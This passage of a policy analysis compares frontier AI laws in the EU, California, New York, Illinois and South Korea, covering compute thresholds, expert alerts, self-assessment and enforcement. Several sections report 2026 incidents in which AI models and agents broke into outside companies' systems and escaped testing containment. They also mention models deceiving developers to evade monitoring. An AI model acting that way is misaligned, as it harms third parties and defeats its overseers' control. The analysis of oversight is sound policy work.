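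The AI Office can also close an alert without giving reasons, although the regulation requires it to give them when it refuses a request for information. The office has to inform the AI Board before it takes measures, so member states might never hear of an alert that it closes without taking any. The regulation also requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for material such as trade secrets, but this requirement doesn't mention alerts. The public might therefore not find out even if a large majority of the panel voted that a model is dangerous.

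This secrecy has a purpose, because an alert might describe an unpatched security flaw or a way to get dangerous biological advice from a model, and publishing it could cause the harm the panel was warning about. But the office could still publish how many alerts it receives and closes without revealing their details.

### What the Commission can do next

If the Commission acts on the alert in the example, it will probably start with a request for information under Article 91. The provider must answer accurately and completely.

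The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself after consulting the Board, but Article 92 of the Act allows this in only two cases. The office can check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the documents it has gathered are not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert", but only in models already in the systemic-risk class. The model in the example is not yet in that class, so the office would have to frame its evaluation as a compliance check, or the Commission would have to designate the model first.

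Designation may be the most important result of an alert about a model below the threshold. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Commission can respond to an alert by placing the model in the class. The provider then has the same duties as if training had taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can hire panel members to carry out an evaluation. It must first check whether the job would compromise any work they are already doing for the panel. If so, another member takes over that work. This is useful because someone who has argued for an alert may not be the best person to test whether it was right.

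The European Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets it request measures when this is "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The article doesn't attach this condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, even though these steps are harsher. A provider facing a recall without an evaluation would no doubt argue that the measure was not "necessary and appropriate".

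These requests are effectively binding, because Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine providers that don't comply. When the office decides to take measures after an alert, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies already have under the EU's general market surveillance rules, such as the right to be heard. The Act's preamble describes these rights as a safeguard where the Act's own procedures don't go far enough (Springlex, 2024).

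### A year of enforcement planned around alerts

The Commission originally intended the panel to matter most before August 2026, when the Commission would gain its full powers over providers. In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (July 2025), Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the coming year. It believed the AI Office could start acting on alerts in August 2025, even with few formal tools. It also hoped the prospect of alerts would encourage companies to sign the voluntary code of practice.

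The plan could not have worked on that schedule, because there was no panel to issue alerts for ten of the twelve months in which they were supposed to fill the gap. The call for experts opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September, six weeks after the duties took effect. The Commission then took another eight and a half months to choose the members, and announced all 60 on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

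During the delay, the Commission could still designate models on its own initiative. But it went the year without the outside warnings it had planned to use, and it could not yet compel providers to hand over documents. When the panel was set up, the Commission was two months away from having the powers that the alerts were meant to substitute for.

### The panel's first months

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), which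 noted that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The same uncertainty would apply to a panel alert about an unreleased model, because Article 90 applies only to models that the Act counts as general-purpose.

On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It covered the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement. The same day, Virkkunen told Reuters that the panel's recommendations would inform the Commission's work with providers, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

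The panel then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, says the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment. The office also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

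As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert, though nobody is required to announce one. The Commission's account of the November meeting doesn't mention an alert, and says members were still defining their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The panel had little reason to issue an alert about OpenAI or Anthropic, because the AI Office was already investigating both and members could have their questions included in its requests without a formal vote.

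### Strengths and limits

Alerts are likely to be more useful when the AI Office has missed a danger or is reluctant to act on it. The clearest case is a model below the threshold from a little-known company. The panel's 60 specialists follow different parts of the field, so they are more likely to notice such a model than the office alone. A formal alert would also make it harder for officials to claim later that nobody had warned them.

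But membership is part-time. Most members work at universities, and others work for research organisations, public bodies or civil society groups. The panel first met in person on 23 November, almost six months after the Commission appointed it. The panel can write a careful opinion on how to test models, but it may struggle to collect evidence and 31 votes in the days after a new model's release. Members who already test models in their main jobs could speed this up, because they would have results before the panel started work.

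The panel also depends on developers for much of the evidence. Members can test a released model from the outside, but they usually can't see how much compute went into it, what the company's internal tests found or how its unreleased models behave. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

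More access would solve only part of the problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would help the panel in particular, because a company's clean test results are weak evidence against an alert if nobody outside knows why the company stopped testing when it did. Hungary has suggested going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

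Even with better evidence, the panel would have no power to make binding decisions, such as classifying a model, ordering a test or stopping a release. There is a reasonable case for this limit, because a recall could cost a company billions, and a decision of that size should come from an authority that answers to the courts and to elected politicians. The case would be stronger if the AI Office had to explain to the panel why it closed an alert.

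The EU panel has far more legal weight than the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN was inviting applications for its panel in autumn 2025, the internet industry association eco reported in *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*. The UN panel assesses research and reports to governments. No regulator has to respond to its findings within two weeks, and no law allows it to start a process that could lead to new duties for a company.

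## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each apply their frontier AI laws to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must work out for themselves whether they have crossed the state threshold. No US state has a counterpart to the EU's scientific panel or an official who can place a model in a regulated class. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start to apply in January 2027.

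### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

California legislators first proposed the 10^26 figure, together with the $100 million cost condition, in SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would also have covered companies that spent $10 million or more developing or modifying somebody else's model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could also have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported.

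In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to the trigger itself, asking whether a threshold should rest on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

Newsom was right that a compute threshold will miss small models that can be dangerous, but that is a reason to add another condition for capable small models, as an earlier draft of the bill had done. The veto left both large and small models without rules. Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system is used in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions. That matters much more for a law about, say, AI in hospitals than for one about models that could help someone build a weapon.

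After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues, with its principle of "trust but verify". Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put that report into practice. Anthropic supported it, while several business and technology groups opposed it or asked for changes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

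SB 53 still uses the 10^26 compute threshold that Newsom had criticised a year before he signed it, but its duties are much lighter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators dropped the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The remaining duties are mostly to publish and report, so a crude threshold does less damage.

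### Two levels of developer

SB 53 applies to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Under the full text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so the duties can begin on the first day of a large training run. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

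The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that follows. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is below the threshold. If the company then spends 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises to about 1.07 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. If the company intended this all along, it was a frontier developer from the start.

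SB 53 doesn't specify whether to count computation spent on synthetic data or on runs that crash, and it gives no California agency the power to settle such questions by regulation. The law is also unclear about companies that build on another firm's model. A modified version may exceed 10^26 FLOP once the original run is included, but the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used". On the most natural reading, a company that adds 10^24 FLOP to another firm's frontier model is not a frontier developer. The EU's indicative test would cover a company modifying a model much sooner, once it used a third of the original compute.

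Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

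Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns.

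A large frontier developer has to do considerably more:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and review it every year
- add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report, including how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
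- give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company

The internal-use duty makes SB 53 clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that stay in-house. Training a model is enough to bring a developer under the law, even if the developer never puts it on the market. The developer doesn't need a transparency report for an unreleased model, but its framework must address the model's risks, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight.

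SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it, so the attorney general would presumably have to rely on another statute.

Because the threshold is based on revenue, a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would be in the lower level however powerful its models were. A small subsidiary of a large retailer would be in the upper level as soon as it trained a frontier model, because its parent's revenue counts. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns.

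### Developers judge their own coverage

SB 53 has no registration system and no equivalent of the EU's two-week notification requirement. A developer estimates its own training compute and decides whether the law applies. If it concludes that a model took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it doesn't have to show anyone the calculation. The attorney general could dispute the figure in court, but would first need a reason to suspect it was wrong.

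Bommasani and colleagues warned, in the report that SB 53 was meant to implement, about letting developers determine for themselves whether they meet a threshold. The problem is worse for compute than for revenue, because many developers no longer disclose how much compute they use. Listed companies publish their revenue, and tax authorities and investors have reason to check it.

The rest of the law has the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 creates no power to inspect a company's records or test its models, and legislators removed a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030.

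Whistleblowers only partly fill the gap. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster, and so knows how much compute a model used, may not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The bill originally covered contractors, but legislators removed them.

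The best-known developers are unlikely to claim that the law doesn't cover them, because that would invite questions. Self-assessment is a bigger problem for companies close to the threshold of 10^26 operations and for those that publish little about their training.

### A second trigger, written by the developer

SB 53 also includes capability thresholds, but the legislature left each company to define its own. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what protections it applies when a model reaches them. The thresholds can have several tiers.

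The company then has to follow its framework. Suppose the framework says the company will not release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until outside experts have tested the safeguards. If the company's own tests show that a model has this capability, releasing it without the outside testing could cost the company up to $1 million. Before 2026, doing so would only have broken a voluntary policy.

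The state enforces this trigger, but the company controls everything else about it, much as it would under a voluntary policy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could set its threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it for years.

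A company can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but doesn't require it to wait before acting on the new version. It could apparently relax a threshold, release the model the next day and publish its reasons three weeks later. Having to defend the change in public is some deterrent, especially if journalists and rival companies compare the old and new versions.

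The penalty may also encourage vague frameworks, by exposing careful companies to more legal risk than careless ones. A company that commits to specific tests and protections is easier to catch in a breach than one that promises to take "appropriate measures".

There is still a good argument for starting with mandatory transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that it suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If legislators had written capability thresholds into the statute in 2025, those thresholds might already need replacing, which would require another statute. Published frameworks also let legislators see which thresholds companies find workable before imposing any of their own.

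### New York and Illinois

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a different definition. A large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. The act also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model through distillation, if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

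On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the RAISE Act's spending test with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

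The amendment simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but it also removed some coverage. The spending test would have covered a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. The final text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no separate rule for distilled models, so a distilled model counts only if it meets the 10^26 threshold itself.

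Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
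| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Filing with the state | None | Every two years, with a public list of filers | Every year, with a public list of filers |
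| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
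| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model with shared definitions and thresholds, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine has the better case on the trigger, since a company's status in one state will almost always be the same in the others. But the duties differ. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days, and a company active in both states will have to meet the shorter one.

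The filing requirements make self-assessment easier to check. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a statement with the state and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. A private company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Both states publish a list of the companies that have filed, so a competitor or journalist can notice if one is missing. But the developer still decides whether it needs to file, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs.

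The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It could presumably explain how to count synthetic data or failed runs, which no California agency can do under SB 53.

Illinois's audits address verification more directly. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its obligations, including those in its own framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

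An auditor could therefore discover that a company ignored its own capability threshold. But the required report doesn't have to judge whether the threshold was sensible, and a company that wrongly decides it is not a large frontier developer won't hire an auditor.

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a business with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million under the EU's 3% limit, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Penalties for several violations could add up. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws don't clearly cap what a company can owe for a continuing violation.

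### Enforcement so far

The first major incident under SB 53 fell below a different threshold in the law. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state concluded that the company did not have to report the break-in as a critical safety incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The reason is that the definition covers only four kinds of incident. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but catastrophic risk is defined by the earlier thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's systems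 without meeting any of these conditions.

Legislators had narrowed the definition late in the process by limiting some categories of incident to those that cause harm. As a result, the reporting duty is weakest for near misses, which are often the most useful to learn from because nobody has been hurt yet. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

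New York and Illinois copied the same definition of a critical safety incident. Their 72-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case because there would still have been no reportable incident.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026). He sued on 15 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

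Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that applies to any business, whatever the size of its models. SB 53 allows such claims because its duties add to those under other laws. If the state wins, general law may be a stronger tool against a dangerous developer than the statute written for the purpose, at least for incidents that cause no deaths or injuries. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

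### Changing who is covered

Only the California legislature can change SB 53's thresholds. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". From 2028, New York will publish recommended changes for its legislature to consider, and Illinois will do the same from 2029.

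Under SB 53, the department should aim for a definition that follows the technological frontier and lets developers tell as early and as simply as possible whether they are covered. People outside the company should be able to check the answer. The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

These aims conflict because no single measure is available early, easy to check and a good guide to capability. The department may well recommend a combination of measures, which would at least help with capable models trained below 10^26 FLOP. The legislature anticipated that problem in SB 53's findings, where it acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

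In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list which companies the law should apply to as one of the main decisions still ahead. They say these early design choices will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so their advice has a good chance of reaching the right people.

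They are more optimistic about verification than Americans for Responsible Innovation. In their view, "trust but verify" lets companies design their own risk management while government bodies check the results. But they recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The first two recommendations concern weaknesses that the Hugging Face case had already exposed.

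If California extended SB 53 to more companies without giving anyone the power to check their claims, it would mostly get more self-assessments. Extra checking alone would still miss any capable laboratory that the law's definitions leave out. The legislature would have to address both problems, and it may have limited time, because a draft federal bill would stop states from regulating model development for three years.

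## South Korea's AI Basic Act and a threshold set by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute reaches a threshold, which the National Assembly left the government to set. The government set it at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as the US states, and added two other conditions. It did this by presidential decree, which needs no vote in the Assembly. The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. At the time, the South Korean government believed that no model anywhere met the conditions.

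### Three conditions

Chambers, a legal publisher, summarises Article 32 of the Act as covering systems whose cumulative compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT released a first draft of that decree in September 2025, nine months after the Assembly had passed the Act. Under the decree, a system must meet all three of these conditions, as the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026):

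- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it may have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or basic rights

The model in the California example reaches 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP after reinforcement learning, and that figure alone would bring its developer under California's law. In South Korea, someone would still have to decide whether the model's technology is among the most advanced and whether the possible harm is broad and serious enough, and neither condition has a numerical threshold.

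English-language accounts often get the first condition wrong. A translation of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the press release that accompanied the revised draft, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", but the decree's threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed. In the European Commission's worked example, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, 100,000 chips would reach a total of 10^26 in about 24 days, but performing 10^26 operations every second would take some 200 billion chips.

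Under the second condition, a model could drop out of the regulated class a few years after its release without anyone revising the decree, since "most advanced" presumably means most advanced at the time. The EU's 10^25 presumption does not lapse in this way.

Because all three conditions must hold, a system trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside Article 32 however capable or dangerous it is, whereas the European Commission could designate it. The law firm Baker Botts, summarising the drafts, referred to systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which suggests that a system below the threshold could also be covered by designation. 김's account of the decree in force doesn't mention this possibility.

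The South Korean trigger is broader than the American ones in that none of its three conditions concerns revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would therefore have the same safety duties as a large company.

### What a covered developer must do

Under Article 32, a company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the science minister. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds that the company may need a risk management plan and measures to protect users.

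A ministry notice specifies details such as what to document and when to file. Guidelines add checklists and examples, but Baker Botts notes that they aren't binding. None of the duties bars a company from releasing a model, and no level of risk automatically blocks a release.

The law also reaches foreign companies whose conduct affects the South Korean market. Some of them must appoint a domestic representative to deal with the government. This duty has its own trigger, based mostly on the size of the business. The ministry's draft listed four criteria:

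- total sales of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million)
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea
- a request from the government for information about an incident

Meeting any one item on the list appears to be enough, since a company that has just had an incident should not escape the requirement because it has few users. A foreign chatbot company could therefore need a representative even if its models were trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. A foreign laboratory with a much more powerful model but few customers might not need one until it had an incident.

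### High-impact AI is a separate category

The Act also regulates "high-impact AI", which is sometimes confused in English-language reports with the systems covered by Article 32, which lawyers call "high-performance AI". Whether a system is high-impact depends partly on its use. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation of the Act, lists ten areas, including energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, the assessment of schoolchildren, and decisions about jobs and loans. The government can add more by decree. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if it could also significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

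| | High-performance AI | High-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute, level of technology and possible harm | Field of use and possible harm |
| Articles of the Act | 32 | 33 to 35 |
| Main duties | Manage risks over the system's life, monitor incidents, report to the minister | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records |
| Help with deciding whether the law applies | Ministry support desk | Support desk, plus formal confirmation, normally within 30 days |
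| Government's view in January 2026 | No model in South Korea or abroad qualifies | No service in South Korea qualifies |

Whether a model is high-impact depends on its use in a listed area rather than on how powerful it is, so a small model that screens loan applications could qualify. A system can also fall into both categories and carry both sets of duties, as Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a US think tank.

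The last row of the table is surprising because banks and employers seem likely to use AI in the listed areas. The reason is probably that officials read the category as covering only fully automated systems, such as self-driving cars that need no human driver in normal use. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports both that description and the government's conclusion. But the definition in CSET's translation doesn't mention full automation, and companies aren't sure how far they can rely on the narrow reading.

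Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, gave examples of the confusion at a seminar in Seoul in November. It is unclear whether the category covers setting insurance premiums, or how much weight an AI score must carry when an employee makes the final decision. Kang also noted that the Act applies to companies that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own system to assess loans might argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the Act (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang wanted the government to rule out that reading.

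The same wording could affect how the compute trigger applies. A developer that kept a frontier model for its own researchers could argue that it had not provided the model to anyone. That argument might also work under the EU's AI Act, but not under California's law.

### Fines and the grace period

According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, if a developer neglects its Article 32 duties, the ministry must investigate and order it to stop or correct the breach. The developer can be fined, up to 30 million won, only if it disobeys that order. The IAPP lists the same maximum fine for failing to appoint a domestic representative or to notify users that a service runs on AI.

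Thirty million won is about $20,000. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be nearly 15,000 times as large. Lee argues that the amount would mean little to most medium-sized or large companies, and recommends phasing in higher penalties. A large developer might still obey an order to protect its reputation or its relations with the government.

In November 2025, the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year in which it would not impose fines. By January 2026, the government was telling reporters that it would not carry out fact-finding investigations either, and would offer advice and education instead. It said it might extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions. The earliest the period could end is January 2027. One lawmaker had wanted to delay the Act itself until January 2029, according to Lee.

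Suspending investigations during the grace period may matter more than suspending fines, because the fines are small and investigations are the ministry's main way of finding out which companies have duties under the act.

### Does any model qualify?

Just before the Act took effect, Jie reported the government's view that no existing model met the criteria. Jie doesn't say which of the three conditions the leading models failed to meet. If they had all used too little compute, the next large training run could change the result. If some had used enough but officials thought them not dangerous enough, developers could learn very little from the 10^26 threshold about whether the law covered them.

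As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have publicly changed its position or named a model that qualifies. But its January assessment now looks harder to defend. In September, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026) described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a system that people cite as the first artificial general intelligence, and noted continuing concern about the use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in cyberattacks. It would be hard to argue that these models don't use the most advanced technology. The break-ins of 2026 also make their potential for serious harm much easier to show, so the main remaining question is how much compute the models took.

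Outsiders can't easily find out which systems count as high-performance. The ministry's description of the decree includes a formal procedure for confirming that a system is high-impact, but none for confirming that one is high-performance. Companies apparently have to determine their own status, though they can ask the support desk for help. During the grace period, the ministry has chosen not to investigate companies that don't ask.

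### Why the government set the threshold so high

The ministry said it chose 10^26 because of regulatory trends abroad, particularly in the United States, and progress in AI technology. It knew about the EU's lower figure, which the same press release lists next to California's. It said its general approach was to promote the industry and regulate only as much as necessary. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the government was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus".

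A shared figure helps developers that operate in several countries, because they can use one estimate of training compute for all of them. But agreement between governments is weak evidence that models become dangerous at 10^26. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in US bills to an executive order by President Joe Biden, so South Korea and the US states did not reach the number independently.

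Officials also called the frontier safety duties a world first, which is true only if the comparison is limited to national laws. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, and California's law had come into force three weeks before South Korea's.

Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, reported that civil society groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", while companies warned that it would damage their competitiveness. Min's opinion piece on the September draft is titled *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. South Korea's human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the decree would probably create gaps and loopholes.

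The industry's complaint is weak when applied to Article 32. A survey in December 2025 found that 98% of 101 South Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply with the Act, but hardly any start-up could afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, so their difficulties must come almost entirely from the rules on labelling and high-impact AI. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank that favours light regulation, makes a better objection. It calls compute thresholds blunt and criticises the Act for demanding paperwork instead of judging how systems perform, and a developer could indeed submit a thorough risk report about an unsafe model.

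A threshold can work as intended before any model meets it, so the fact that the law covers nobody yet is not necessarily a flaw. If the government expected dangerous models in 2027, a law that covered none in January 2026 would have been early. The stronger criticism is that the conditions are vague, the government publishes no reasoning about individual models, and nobody is currently checking. A model could therefore cross the threshold without anyone outside the company finding out.

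### What the Assembly gave up

Leaving the number to a decree has the advantage of speed. The ministry opened its formal consultation on 12 November 2025, and the decree was in force ten weeks later. On 21 May 2026 the ministry proposed amendments to take effect on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Those amendments dealt with matters such as public procurement and help for people who struggle to use AI, but the government could presumably revise the compute figure on a similar schedule.

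The Assembly can move quickly too, at least when a change is uncontroversial. It amended the Act twice before the Act took effect, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of amendments (KLRI, 2026). The second amendment consisted mostly of administrative reforms and support for the industry, according to Shin & Kim. A proposal to bring more developers under the safety duties would almost certainly meet more resistance, and this is the best argument for letting the government set the threshold.

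But the government can loosen the rule as quickly as it can tighten it. Suppose a South Korean company is about to train its first model above 10^26 FLOP. The ministry could propose raising the threshold to 10^27, take comments for 40 days and have the change in force within about ten weeks. The Assembly could reverse the change only by amending the Act. In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council could block a comparable delegated act before it took effect.

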